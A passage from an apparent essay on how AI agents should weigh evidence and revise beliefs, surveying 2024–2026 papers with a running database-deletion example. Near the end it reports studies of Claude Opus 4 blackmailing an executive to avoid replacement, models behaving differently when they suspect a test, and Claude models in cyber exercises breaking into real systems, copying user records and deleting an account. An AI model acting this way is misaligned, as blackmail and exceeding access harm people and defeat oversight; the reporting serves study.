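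In the paper's main example, an agent calls a tool named "risk_expert" to assess a task. The tool is only a prompt to a second language model, which replies "High risk". The surrounding software presents that reply in the same place as every other tool result, so the agent reads it like the result of a database query. In the orders_2 case, the agent might suspect from the name that the database is a copy and send the name to a classification tool. If the model behind the tool also guesses from the name, the agent can record that a tool confirmed its suspicion, even though nobody has looked inside the database.

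The same thing can happen without tools. One agent writes an analysis, a second agent writes that the analysis is correct, and the system marks the claim as validated. Romanchuk and Bondar compare such claims to Gettier's cases, which depend on coincidence, but these cases result from the software's design.

The paper also proves that the problem is unavoidable under three assumptions. These are that the software treats agents' statements and tool results as the same kind of thing, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets statements from language models affect which claims count as established. Claims can then help to certify themselves, even if the tool uses a better model. The proof is sound but adds little to the assumptions. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how often laundering causes real mistakes.

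Their remedy is to label tools by what they do. An "observer", such as a sensor or a database query, returns information about the world. A "computation" sorts or filters what an observer returned, and a "generator", such as a language model, produces new claims. Only observers and computations may supply observations, and a generator's output counts as weak support however good the generator is.

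These labels seem to underrate generators. If a second model has a record of identifying test copies correctly in four cases out of five, its answer is evidence in the same way as the engineer's. The main risk is that the same misleading name may fool both models, so treating their agreement as independent confirmation would be double counting. The labels also overrate observers. A query may accurately return a description field that reads "test copy" when another language model filled in that field last month. A label on the tool won't show this, so each claim needs its own label recording where it came from.

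### Keeping the reasons with the belief

In 1979, long before language models, Jon Doyle designed a truth maintenance system, a program that records why it holds each belief. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of research on belief change, describes how such systems work. Each belief is a node marked IN if the system currently accepts it and OUT if it doesn't, and links record which beliefs support which others. When an assumption is dropped, the system follows the links and withdraws whatever depended on it. When it finds a contradiction, it traces the links back to the assumptions responsible and gives up as few of them as it can.

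*PACMI* (2026), which applies the idea to agents' memories, also mentions a variant that Johan de Kleer published in 1986. His system labels each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds, so it can track several possible situations at once. For example, it could record that orders_2 is a copy if the register is current, but leave open whether it is a copy if the register is out of date.

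Agents need something like this because they can keep a note after the reason for it no longer holds. Suppose the agent confirms in the morning that the database orders_2 is on a test server and records "orders_2 is safe to delete". At noon an administrator announces that the server now handles live traffic, without mentioning orders_2. In the afternoon the engineer asks for the deletion. Because the note doesn't name the server, the agent doesn't connect it to the announcement and deletes a live database, even though every record was accurate when it was written.

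Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, measured this kind of failure in long simulated conversations. Before publishing an item, such as a software library, their agent could either check it, at a cost, or rely on a remembered check. Sometimes something the item depended on had failed since that check, for instance because someone had revoked a signing key. With a memory made of separate facts, the agent published 62% of the items affected by such a failure. It published 55% when the failure was one step away in the chain of dependencies and 71% when it was three or more steps away. Even with a memory large enough to see everything at once, the agent published 25%, so a bigger context window isn't a full solution.

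Their alternative, Tether, adds one field to each remembered check, listing the exact versions its result depended on. Before each request, an ordinary program follows these links through the whole memory. If anything a result depended on has failed or has a newer version, the program changes "passed" to "not established" rather than "failed", which fits Pollock's account of undercutting defeaters. With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of the affected items and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. Discarding every remembered result after any failure was equally safe but took 32% more checks than Tether.

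All of this depends on recording the links between each item and what it depends on. When the users in the simulation described what an item depended on in one conversation and asked for the check in another, the rate of bad publications with Tether rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. Other designs have the same difficulty. In *PACMI*'s tests, human or automated annotation supplied the links in advance. *TRACE* (2026), which manages memory shared by several agents, has one model propose that a later observation undermines an earlier statement and another judge the proposal, with no guarantee that they find every case. *PACMI* also keeps withdrawn records, since an old record can still be the right answer to a question about the past, such as an investigator's question about what the agent believed at noon.

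### Tags that limit what an agent may assert

A simpler approach is to label each claim with its origin. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) borrows the term "source monitoring" from psychology for the ability to distinguish what one observed from what one inferred or imagined. Agents that store their past as plain text lose much of this ability. The paper's memory system keeps verbatim evidence, search cues and claims separate. Only claims can serve as facts, and each must point to the words that support it.

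On 400 questions about long conversations, this memory scored an average of 48.3 out of 100, against 40.7 for the best competing system. On questions that the conversation didn't answer, where the agent should have said so, it scored 37.5 against 25.0 for the next best. Some of that advantage may come from the design's explicit instruction to reply "insufficient evidence". *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) similarly separates facts tied to a source from conclusions that the agent may later revise, so that a mistaken inference can't overwrite a fact. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) proposes that a memory include its origin along with details such as the period for which it is valid, any conflict with other memories, and the later actions it influenced.

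Cochinescu's system goes a step further and lets the label limit how firmly the agent may speak. It tags each claim as remembered from training, retrieved from a store of documents, inferred by a rule, or told to it by the user. The software assigns the tag according to the path that produced the claim, so the model can't promote its own guesses. The system also estimates its confidence in two ways and uses the lower figure. The tag and the confidence together determine what it may say:

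| Origin of the claim | Confidence below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered | Decline to answer | Tentative answer | Plain assertion |
| Retrieved | Tentative answer | Fairly confident answer | Plain assertion |
| Inferred | Decline to answer | Tentative answer | Fairly confident answer |
| Told | Tentative answer | Fairly confident answer | Fairly confident answer |

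Cochinescu then removed the tags and used confidence alone to decide whether to answer. In a synthetic test with a simulated model, the share of answers that were confident and false rose from 9.4% to 14.1%. With a real model of half a billion parameters answering questions about 60 countries, it rose from 1.8% to 3.1%, which was less than the two-percentage-point increase that Cochinescu had set in advance as the smallest that would matter. A version that asserted every answer was confidently wrong 8.7% of the time, so most of the improvement came from declining to answer when confidence was low, rather than from the tags.

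The tags also made the system hedge many true claims, because the table stopped it from stating them plainly. Its "fairly confident" answers were correct 96.8% of the time, and all of them were claims that it had inferred or that a user had told it. The "told" tag also didn't keep out false claims. When a user corrected the system about something it had no record of, it accepted the correction every time, including all 62 false ones. It would accept the engineer's claim about orders_2 in the same way.

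These are weak results about a tiny model, and they concern trivia. Inferences about capital cities and continents are nearly always right, so capping them was bound to look wasteful. An agent's inferences about an unfamiliar server are much less reliable, and a cap might be more useful there. The four tags would also need to change, because none clearly fits an answer that a tool gets from a second model.

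### Evidence that someone made up

Knowing that a claim came from a document helps little if the document is fake. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how fabricated evidence affects language models in *The Facade of Truth*. They had a language model derive false claims, some blatant and others subtly distorted, from genuine news articles in eight subject areas. For each claim, they had models write supporting material, such as invented expert statements, and revise it until it no longer looked obviously false. Human experts judged 89.5% of this material credible. The test set contained 4,800 claims, and each model rated how far it believed a claim from 1 to 5, with and without the fabricated evidence.

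The models mostly rejected the claims without the evidence, but their belief scores rose by 93% on average when they were given it. GPT-5's score on the subtlest claims went from 1.94 to 3.91, or from disbelief to near belief. A single piece of evidence produced most of the effect, while unrevised first drafts of the evidence had little effect or even lowered the scores. Qwen-turbo, which could run with or without explicit reasoning, gave scores 23% higher when it reasoned. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes a model better at fitting the evidence into a coherent story, which is different from checking whether the evidence is true.

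Fabricated evidence also changed the models' advice. The researchers asked 800 questions of the kind people bring to a chatbot, such as whether they need a vaccination. GPT-5 changed its suggestion in 29% of cases, often from a cautious one to a riskier one, and Qwen2.5-72B changed its suggestion in 37.6%.

An evidentialist would expect a model's belief to rise when experts find a document credible and the model has no specific reason to doubt it, so not all of this is a failure. Every claim in the test set was false, so a model that ignored all evidence would have scored best. The results for the blatant claims are more worrying, because the models already knew enough to reject them. GPT-5's belief in those claims still rose from 1.19 to 2.86.

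The proposed remedy is a warning from a second model, which reads the evidence first and describes what its author seems to be trying to achieve. This description is placed before the evidence. Average belief scores fell by between 8.4% and 40.9%, depending on the combination of models. Warnings written by GPT-4.1 worked best, but GPT-4.1 had also written the fabricated evidence, which may have made the deception easier for it to spot. Even with those warnings, GPT-5's score on the subtlest claims fell only to 2.81, well above the 1.94 it gave with no evidence at all. With warnings from Qwen2.5-72B, it fell to 3.51.

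It is also unclear whether the warnings help models detect deception. To show that intent is recognisable, Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the evidence by whether it supported or opposed the claim, and GPT-5 classified about 99% as supporting it. But honest evidence for a true claim also supports it. A warning that made a model more suspicious of everything would lower its scores on this test and also make it doubt a genuine traffic log.

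### Whether the source should count at all

Knowing who made an argument can distort an agent's judgement of it, so it may seem fairer and safer to judge the argument and ignore its source. In a preregistered study, Loi gave AI systems fixed policy arguments under different names and collected 2,976 ratings of their strength. GPT-6 Sol rated one national-security argument at 0.36 out of 1 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and at 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the two names produced nearly equal ratings, 0.74 and 0.72. A general dislike of CODEPINK can't explain this pattern, because it would have lowered both of the group's scores. In the written assessments that Loi examined, the systems often seemed to count it against an argument when they doubted that the named group would make it.

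Loi nevertheless thinks a system should consider sources. A reader can inspect every step of a mathematical proof, so the author's identity adds nothing. But most of what an AI system reads contains premises the system can't check, and whether to believe them depends partly on who asserts them and how that person would know. The fabricated evidence in Wan and colleagues' experiment shows the danger of judging content alone, since its authors had revised it to make its content look right.

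Loi proposes judging three things separately: how good the reasoning is, how credible the source is on this subject, and whether the source really said it. Suppose the engineer writes that orders_2 must be a copy because the nightly backup job created it and that job only makes copies. The agent can tell that the inference is valid without knowing who wrote it, but the two premises are testimony. If the agent learns that the message came from someone else's account, it should lower its trust in the premises but not in the inference.

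Unlike the systems in Loi's study, an agent can also check claims for itself. Once it has read the backup job's configuration and queried the database, the engineer's word about orders_2 matters much less. Her identity still matters for whether she is allowed to order the deletion.

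## Contrary evidence: when an agent should change its mind, and whether it does

Suppose the agent looks inside orders_2 before deleting it and finds a customer order from one minute ago. The engineer called the database a test copy, and test copies sometimes contain odd rows. The agent would never finish a job if it dropped its beliefs at every odd row, but it would delete the shop's orders if nothing could change its mind. How much it should lower its confidence that the database is a test copy depends on how surprising the row would be in one, and on what else the agent has seen.

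### How far a belief should move

Bayes' rule gives an exact answer if someone can put numbers on the evidence. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. In odds form, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

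The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. In the earlier example of three reports that orders_2 was a copy, each independent report had a ratio of four.

Now suppose the agent is 95% sure that orders_2 is a copy, then finds five signs that it is live: the fresh order, a connection from the shop's public website, a card payment, an invoice run scheduled for tonight and a customer's support ticket. If the signs are independent and each is three times as likely on a live database as on a copy, each one divides the odds that orders_2 is a copy by three.

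| Signs seen | Odds that orders_2 is a copy | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 1 | 19 to 3 | 86% |
| 2 | 19 to 9 | 68% |
| 3 | 19 to 27 | 41% |
| 4 | 19 to 81 | 19% |
| 5 | 19 to 243 | 7% |

No single sign is conclusive, and after the first, the agent should still think that orders_2 is probably a copy. But if it reasons each time that a good test copy would look like this too, it is treating each sign as equally likely whether or not orders_2 is a copy. Each likelihood ratio is then one, so the odds are still 19 to 1 after all five signs. The agent remains 95% sure that orders_2 is a copy, when it should consider that about 7% likely.

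An agent can make nearly the same mistake while judging every sign correctly. If it records only "probably still a copy" in its notes after each sign, it may start again from 95% at the next one. After five signs it would then still be at 86%, when the five together should have brought it down to 7%.

As with copied reports, an agent shouldn't count signs with a common cause as separate evidence. For example, one script that replays live traffic into the shop's test databases could explain the order, the connection and the payment.

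### Which belief to give up

Agents seldom have likelihood ratios. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of belief change, now known as AGM, that doesn't use probabilities. It represents a reasoner's beliefs as a set of accepted sentences and everything that follows from them. If a new sentence is consistent with the set, the reasoner just adds it. If it contradicts the set, the reasoner should first give up only as many old beliefs as it must to remove the contradiction, then add the new sentence.

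Suppose the agent believes that orders_2 is a test copy, that test copies take no customer orders, and that its queries return accurate results. Then a query returns a customer's order from a minute ago. The agent can stop believing that orders_2 is a copy, decide that some copies do take orders, or stop trusting the query. Any of these restores consistency, and logic alone doesn't determine which to choose. AGM theorists add a ranking of beliefs by "entrenchment", which is how reluctant the agent is to give each one up. The agent gives up the least entrenched belief first.

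An agent can satisfy the AGM requirements whether that ranking reflects the strength of its grounds or what it needs to finish its task. If the ranking reflects the strength of its grounds, the agent should stop believing the engineer's one sentence before it doubts the accuracy of a database query. If the ranking reflects what the task needs, the agent will give up "orders_2 is a copy" last and revise its view of test copies instead.

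The original theory also assumes that the reasoner accepts every new sentence, which is dangerous for a system that reads web pages and messages from strangers. Later logicians developed versions in which the reasoner may reject new information. An agent can avoid some of the trouble by being careful about what it adds to its beliefs. If a database query returns a row recording an order, the agent can be almost certain that the query returned that row, but it should be readier to question whether a customer placed the order, because that is an inference.

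### What happens after a false observation

One way to test whether agents revise their beliefs is to plant a false observation in a run that would otherwise succeed. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, does this with questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The researchers took runs in which an agent had answered correctly, replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue with tools that worked correctly. They tested three models with six kinds of corruption, for 3,175 runs in total.

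In 87.5% of the judged runs, the agent still ended with the right answer. In 54.8%, it did so without acknowledging that the earlier output was wrong, so only about a third of the runs had both a right answer and an open correction. Recovery rates were 94% to 98% for GPT-4.1 and 71% to 78% for Llama-3.3-70B. Agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence, but they usually failed to notice when fluent text was wrong.

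The high recovery rate probably overstates how well agents recover in general. Each model had already answered these questions correctly once, and the later tool calls gave it another chance to find the right answer. The models were also trained on a lot of Wikipedia and could have answered some questions from memory, which isn't possible for questions about a particular shop's servers. A silent recovery is harmless in a quiz, but in a longer job the false output may stay in the agent's notes, where a later step could use it, and an engineer who reads the record will find no mention of a problem.

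*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) measures whether agents notice a failure separately from whether they recover from it, in 1,920 trials with six models. When a tool reported an error, agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When the tool returned a wrong value in the correct format, they did so in 58.8%. Agents also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so wrong values raised the rate by only 32 percentage points. Prompting agents to check after each call did not close the gap between reported errors and wrong values. An agent will therefore probably notice a problem when a query fails with "permission denied", but it may miss one when a query on a table with a million rows returns an empty result.

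### Ignoring the evidence

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) instead had Claude read the complete records of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of the runs, evidence contradicting the mistake appeared in the record before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on as before.

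The running example comes from a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Two observations in the record showed the mistake.

These numbers don't conflict with the 87.5% recovery rate, because Wang, Wen and colleagues looked only at runs that had failed, while the corrupted runs all began as successes. We can't estimate from either study how often an ordinary agent overlooks contrary evidence. The researchers also haven't yet had people check Claude's annotations, though each one points to a specific place in the record. The failures do show that noticing trouble is not enough. In 34 runs the agent responded to the trouble, usually with a retry or a new plan, but never fully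 removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the trouble.

Part of the explanation may be that agents form firm beliefs about the result of an action before they see it. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examines 100 cases from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, in which an agent's reasoning neglected what it had just observed. The researchers probed the agent's belief before it acted, after it acted but before it saw the result, and after it saw the result. The agent had no strong belief at first, held a strong and wrong one once it had acted, and became only slightly less confident after seeing the result. All 100 cases were chosen because they were failures, but the same pattern could plausibly occur elsewhere. For example, an agent that runs a repair command might be convinced that the repair worked before it reads the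 output.

### Explaining the evidence away

An agent can also accept the evidence but explain why it doesn't count against its belief. This is sometimes reasonable, since some test databases do receive replayed live traffic. But the explanation might be wrong, so the agent should still become somewhat less confident, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate by how much.

Suppose the agent's initial 95% was made up of 90 points for an ordinary copy and 5 points for an elaborate copy that receives live traffic, with the last 5 points for a live database. The elaborate copy would produce all five signs as often as a live database would. The ordinary copy would produce each of them a third as often, so its weight shrinks by a factor of 243, from 90 to 0.37. The other two keep their weights of 5. The probability of some kind of copy is now:

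(0.37 + 5) ÷ (0.37 + 5 + 5) = 52%

So an agent with a legitimate explanation for everything it has seen should still lower its confidence from 95% to 52%. If it stays at 95%, it is reasoning as if the elaborate copy had been its main hypothesis from the start. In the 2026 incidents, Claude models similarly explained signs of real systems as features of a realistic simulation.

Agents can also miss contrary evidence because they never look for it. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) asked models to discover a hidden rule by proposing examples and being told whether they fit. Models tended to propose examples that fitted their current guess, and the more they did this, the less often they found the rule. Success rates ranged from 6% to 78%. An agent with this habit would check whether orders_2 contains dummy customers but not whether the website writes to it.

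Models that reasoned at greater length did better on that task. Longer reasoning also helped in one case in *DERELAB* (2026), which tests how models revise conclusions when exceptions turn up. It reports statistically significant confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes, in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task, but the bias nearly vanished on one type of task when the model Qwen3-32B used extended thinking. Longer reasoning doesn't always help, though. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, reasoning models noticed fewer tool faults than the ordinary versions of the same models, and made more new plans without recovering more often.

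### Why predictable drift is irrational

It is hard to tell from one case whether an explanation was reasonable or an excuse. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks for a pattern across many cases. It relies on the fact that a Bayesian reasoner cannot predict which way its own belief will move on average.

For example, take an agent that is 80% sure orders_2 is a copy and is about to search for recent orders. It would find some 90% of the time in a live database and 30% of the time in a copy. The overall chance of finding orders is:

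0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

If it finds orders, its confidence that this is a copy falls to 0.24 ÷ 0.42, or 57%. If it finds none, its confidence rises to 0.56 ÷ 0.58, or 97%. Weighting each result by its probability gives:

0.42 × 57% + 0.58 × 97% = 80%

The agent's confidence is more likely to rise than to fall, but the possible fall is larger, and the expected change is exactly zero. If the agent knew that the search would leave it at 90% on average, it would already have reason to be at 90%. Rational confidence therefore behaves like what probability theory calls a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value. When a model's reasoning reliably makes it more confident in the view it already favored, either it was underconfident at the start or it is overconfident at the end, given the information it had at each point.

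To compute the Martingale Score, the researchers record the model's belief before and after reasoning on many questions, then fit a straight line that predicts the change from the starting belief. The score is the slope of that line. A Bayesian reasoner scores zero on average, and a positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall. At a score of 0.10, a belief that starts at 80% will on average move 5 percentage points further upward than one that starts at 30%.

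He and colleagues applied this to six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasts of real events, debates about values, and decisions on whether to accept academic papers. GPT-4o read the models' reasoning and estimated how strongly they believed each claim. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt had positive scores. The average score per reasoning step was 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for debates about values, and the drift can add up over several steps. Telling the models to think critically barely reduced the overall average, from 0.075 to 0.072. In forecasting, predictions were less accurate in setups with larger scores.

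An agent that never changes its mind scores exactly zero, so a score of zero does not prove that an agent is rational. The score can detect an agent that talks itself into a belief, but it will miss one that ignores its query results. The study also focused on what models do while thinking and left their response to outside evidence for later work.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, supplied that outside evidence. Five more recent models, GPT-5.4 among them, chose batches of chemistry and biology experiments, saw the results, and chose again. The researchers first corrected a flaw in the score. If the judge happens to read the starting belief too high, the next reading will tend to be lower, and a perfectly rational agent will appear to be overreacting. After the correction, the models still overreacted. Their scores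 were negative at every step, and their beliefs swung most after the first batch of results, when they seemed to replace most of what they had believed before. (The flaw pushes scores down, so it can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found.)

The two results fit together if models drift toward their existing opinion when they have only their own reasoning, and overreact when they get new data. That hasn't been tested directly on one set of models, and the overreaction may not last through a long task. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B updated by about the right amount in the early rounds of repeated games and by too little in later ones. The order of evidence can also matter, although under Bayes' rule it makes no difference when the pieces of evidence are independent. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human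 Persuasion Games* (2026) gave models evidence in mock criminal trials and found that weak evidence arriving after strong evidence sharply lowered the probability of conviction.

### Clinging to an answer and giving in to criticism

People who use chatbots often notice that a model will defend a wrong answer and then abandon a right one as soon as someone objects. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, separated these two tendencies. They asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, and measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two answers. They then told the model the answer and accuracy of a fictitious adviser model, and asked for a final choice. The model could see its own first answer in half of the conditions, and in the other half the researchers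 replaced that answer with "xx".

Gemma 3 12B, the model tested most, changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first choice was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the answer was visible and the model received no advice, it never changed its mind, and its confidence was about 21 points too high, even though the only new information it had was its own earlier answer. Simple copying doesn't explain this, because in a separate test with easy questions the model usually corrected a wrong answer that the researchers had attributed to it.

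When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered the model's confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule allows. Supporting advice moved it by almost exactly the right amount. The overreaction is clearest for the least accurate advisers. On a question with two options, opposing advice of accuracy *a* multiplies the odds on the first answer by (1 − *a*) ÷ *a*, so a Bayesian should switch only if its confidence in that answer was below *a*.

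| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Bayes' rule favours switching below | Gemma switched more than half the time below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% confidence | 77% confidence |
| 60% | 60% confidence | 92% confidence |
| 70% | 70% confidence | 96% confidence |

On a question with two possible answers, an adviser who is right half the time provides no evidence. Gemma still gave up most answers that it held with less than 77% confidence. This is yielding to pressure rather than overreacting to evidence, since the advice contained none.

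Both biases also appeared in GPT-4o. These models are old, and answering questions about latitude is very different from running a server. But the experiment's design applies well to agents, because an agent always has its earlier statements in its context, which is the condition where models cling to their answers. Showing the evidence about orders_2 to a fresh copy of the model, without the first agent's conclusion, would remove that influence.

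Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. An agent can also give in to claims in a tool's output. *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance* (2025) distinguishes these from users' claims and counts how often either kind leads an agent to run an unnecessary or unsafe function, including in runs where it otherwise completes its task.

A user's objection can be evidence that the agent is wrong, because users know things that agents don't. It counts as evidence if the user is more likely to object when the agent is wrong than when it is right. If the engineer writes "are you sure?" after every answer, the question gives the agent no information, but if she writes it for the first time in a month, it may be strong evidence.

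### How much evidence stands behind a belief

Two beliefs held with the same confidence can call for different amounts of revision when new evidence arrives. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen 20 heads in 40 both expect heads half the time, but another toss should move the first person much more. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls a belief's resistance to new evidence its weight and measures it in new observations. A belief based on 64 tosses should have a weight of 64, whether the model read the full sequence or only the totals.

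In nine open-weight models, the 64 tosses counted as 20 to 53 observations when presented as a sequence and 9 to 151 when presented as totals. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was no closer to 64 than the smallest, with 8 billion. In the smaller models, a summary counted as a few dozen observations whether it reported 8 tosses or 64. Li and colleagues conclude that models keep the answer without the evidence behind it, and reconstruct how much that evidence should count from whatever text they are rereading.

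An agent with the line "orders_2 is a test copy" in its notes might therefore hold to it just as firmly against new evidence after one glance as after sixty checks. The study suggests an easy improvement. When the models reasoned first and wrote the counts into their context, they gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 observations in either form. A note such as "copy, according to one message, no query run" might similarly help an agent weigh a belief by the evidence behind it, although coin tosses are a much tidier kind of evidence. This also depends on the note being right, because the models followed the written count even when they had miscounted.

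Models may also update their beliefs better if they use software for the arithmetic. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context, but concludes that current models could handle complex updates with suitable tools.

### When holding firm is right

Contrary evidence can be false, and someone may have fabricated it to mislead the agent. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, complain that developers test agents' performance but never their scepticism. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compares agents given faithful search results, misleading ones, or none, and studies cases where misleading results leave an agent worse off than no results.

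An agent that knows something should still consider evidence against it, because new evidence can destroy knowledge. The philosopher Gilbert Harman made this point in reply to an old argument, which he credited to Saul Kripke, that a person who knows something may ignore all evidence against it. By that argument, if I know that orders_2 is a copy, then any evidence that it is live must be misleading, and I should disregard misleading evidence. But after reading the traffic log, I may no longer know that orders_2 is a copy, and then I am no longer entitled to call the log misleading. An agent that reasons "this is a test, so the log must be fake" makes the same mistake.

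An agent can follow Bayes' rule and hold firm without this trick. Suppose a monitoring system flags 90% of live databases as live, but also 5% of copies, so an alert has a likelihood ratio of 18 in favour of "live". If an agent is 95% sure, on the engineer's word, that a database is a copy, the alert should lower its odds from 19:1 to 19:18, which leaves it 51% sure. If another agent has read the backup configuration and is 99.9% sure, its odds should fall from 999:1 to 999:18, which leaves it 98% sure. The same alert should therefore leave the first agent undecided and barely move the second. The second agent hasn't ignored the alert, and three or four more independent ones would change its mind.

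In 2024, agents did badly at holding firm when they should. *Tools Fail* (2024) gave models a broken calculator, and many copied its wrong results and invented a justification. Their accuracy fell by as much as 47% below what it was without a calculator. Agents did better in *ToolGate* (2026), which studies agents that use tools to answer questions about images. In 309 cases the agent's answer was right before the call and the tool's output was wrong, and the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). A low rate doesn't by itself show that an agent uses evidence well, because an agent that ignored its tools entirely would never have switched.

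For this reason, a fair test has to include true corrections as well as false ones. Cochinescu's system, which tags each claim with its origin, rejects a user's correction to any belief it holds with at least 75% confidence, unless its document store supports the correction. It accepts corrections to beliefs it holds with less confidence. With the half-billion-parameter model, the system accepted 44% of true corrections to beliefs it held and 15% of false ones. It can tell them apart to some extent, but it rejected more than half of the true ones.

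Oddly, the rule has the system accept a user's correction to a weak belief even when the system's own documents contradict it. Requiring independent support still makes sense for strong beliefs, and an agent with tools can often get that support itself, for example by looking up which database the website writes to.

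## Context: agents that took real systems for a simulation

A new order in orders_2 is evidence against it being a test copy only because test copies don't normally receive orders. An agent that thinks it is in a training exercise, where someone has filled every database with convincing fake data, will interpret the same row differently. An agent's context is the situation it believes it is in, and a mistake about that can distort how it interprets everything else.

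### Zebras and painted mules

In 1970, the philosopher Fred Dretske described a father who takes his son to the zoo, sees some striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras", and tells the boy that they are zebras. He surely knows that they are. But he has no evidence that they aren't cleverly painted mules, which would look the same from where he stands. Dretske concluded that the father knows they are zebras without knowing that they aren't painted mules, even though zebras can't be mules. Many philosophers reject that conclusion but keep the idea behind it, which they call the relevant alternatives theory. It holds that to know something, a person has to rule out only the alternatives that are relevant in the situation.

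If the local paper has reported that this zoo paints its mules, the father can no longer rely on the stripes. The animals and his eyesight haven't changed, but he now needs better evidence, such as a closer look at the coat.

Philosophers disagree about what makes an alternative relevant. On one view, it depends on the facts of the situation. In Goldman's famous case, a man drives through a district full of fake barn fronts and happens to look at a real barn. Goldman judged that the man doesn't know it is a barn, even though he has never heard of the fakes. On another view, it depends on what people have in mind. David Lewis held that a possibility can't be properly ignored while someone is attending to it, so the father could lose his knowledge just because the boy asks about painted mules.

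For an agent on the shop's servers, the possibility that the whole company is simulated is as far-fetched as the possibility that a zebra in an ordinary zoo is a painted mule. In a security exercise, a simulated company is a relevant alternative because developers do build them for agents to attack. But exercises also go wrong, so the possibility that the systems are real is relevant too.

An agent can't rule out a perfect replica of the internet by inspecting it more closely, since the replica would look exactly like the real one, but it can judge which is more likely. Suppose it starts out 97.9% sure that it is in an ordinary, limited simulation. It gives 2% to the possibility that someone left a real connection open by mistake, and 0.1% to a complete replica of the internet. Then it finds evidence that no limited simulation could produce. That leaves the other two possibilities, with odds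 still 20 to 1 in favor of the real connection, so the agent should be about 95% sure that the connection is real. I invented these figures, but people leave connections open by mistake far more often than they build complete replicas of the internet.

### Models that suspect a test

Developers put language models through many staged situations before release, so a model often has reason to suspect a test. In June 2025, Anthropic published a study of agentic misalignment in which models ran a fictional company's email and could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. In one version, Anthropic prompted Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real or a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was a test.

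The researchers sorted those runs by what the model said, but they did not control what it believed. A model already inclined to refuse might have been more likely to call the situation a test. Still, the gap is large enough that good behaviour in a safety test may be poor evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

This problem has grown with newer models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three slightly earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) reports Anthropic's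 warning that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

The direction can vary because "this is a test" can imply two different things. In the blackmail study, it suggested that someone was checking the model's conduct, which should make a model more careful. In a security exercise, it suggests that the targets are fake and nobody can get hurt, which should make a model less careful. The models in the Claude incidents mostly reasoned in the second way.

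### The four incidents

Anthropic first described three of these incidents on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A much longer account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), followed on September 9 and added a fourth. Anthropic developed the models, ran the evaluations and wrote both accounts, so nearly everything known about the four incidents comes from a company with an interest in how people judge them. It has released the transcript of the most serious run, which outsiders can check.

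All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice target to retrieve hidden data. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access and did not specify which systems were in scope. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* on this point because, by Anthropic's account, the models did not escape from anything.

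| Model | Runs | What it did to real systems | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target; in the worst run, copied user records and deleted an account | It lost access |
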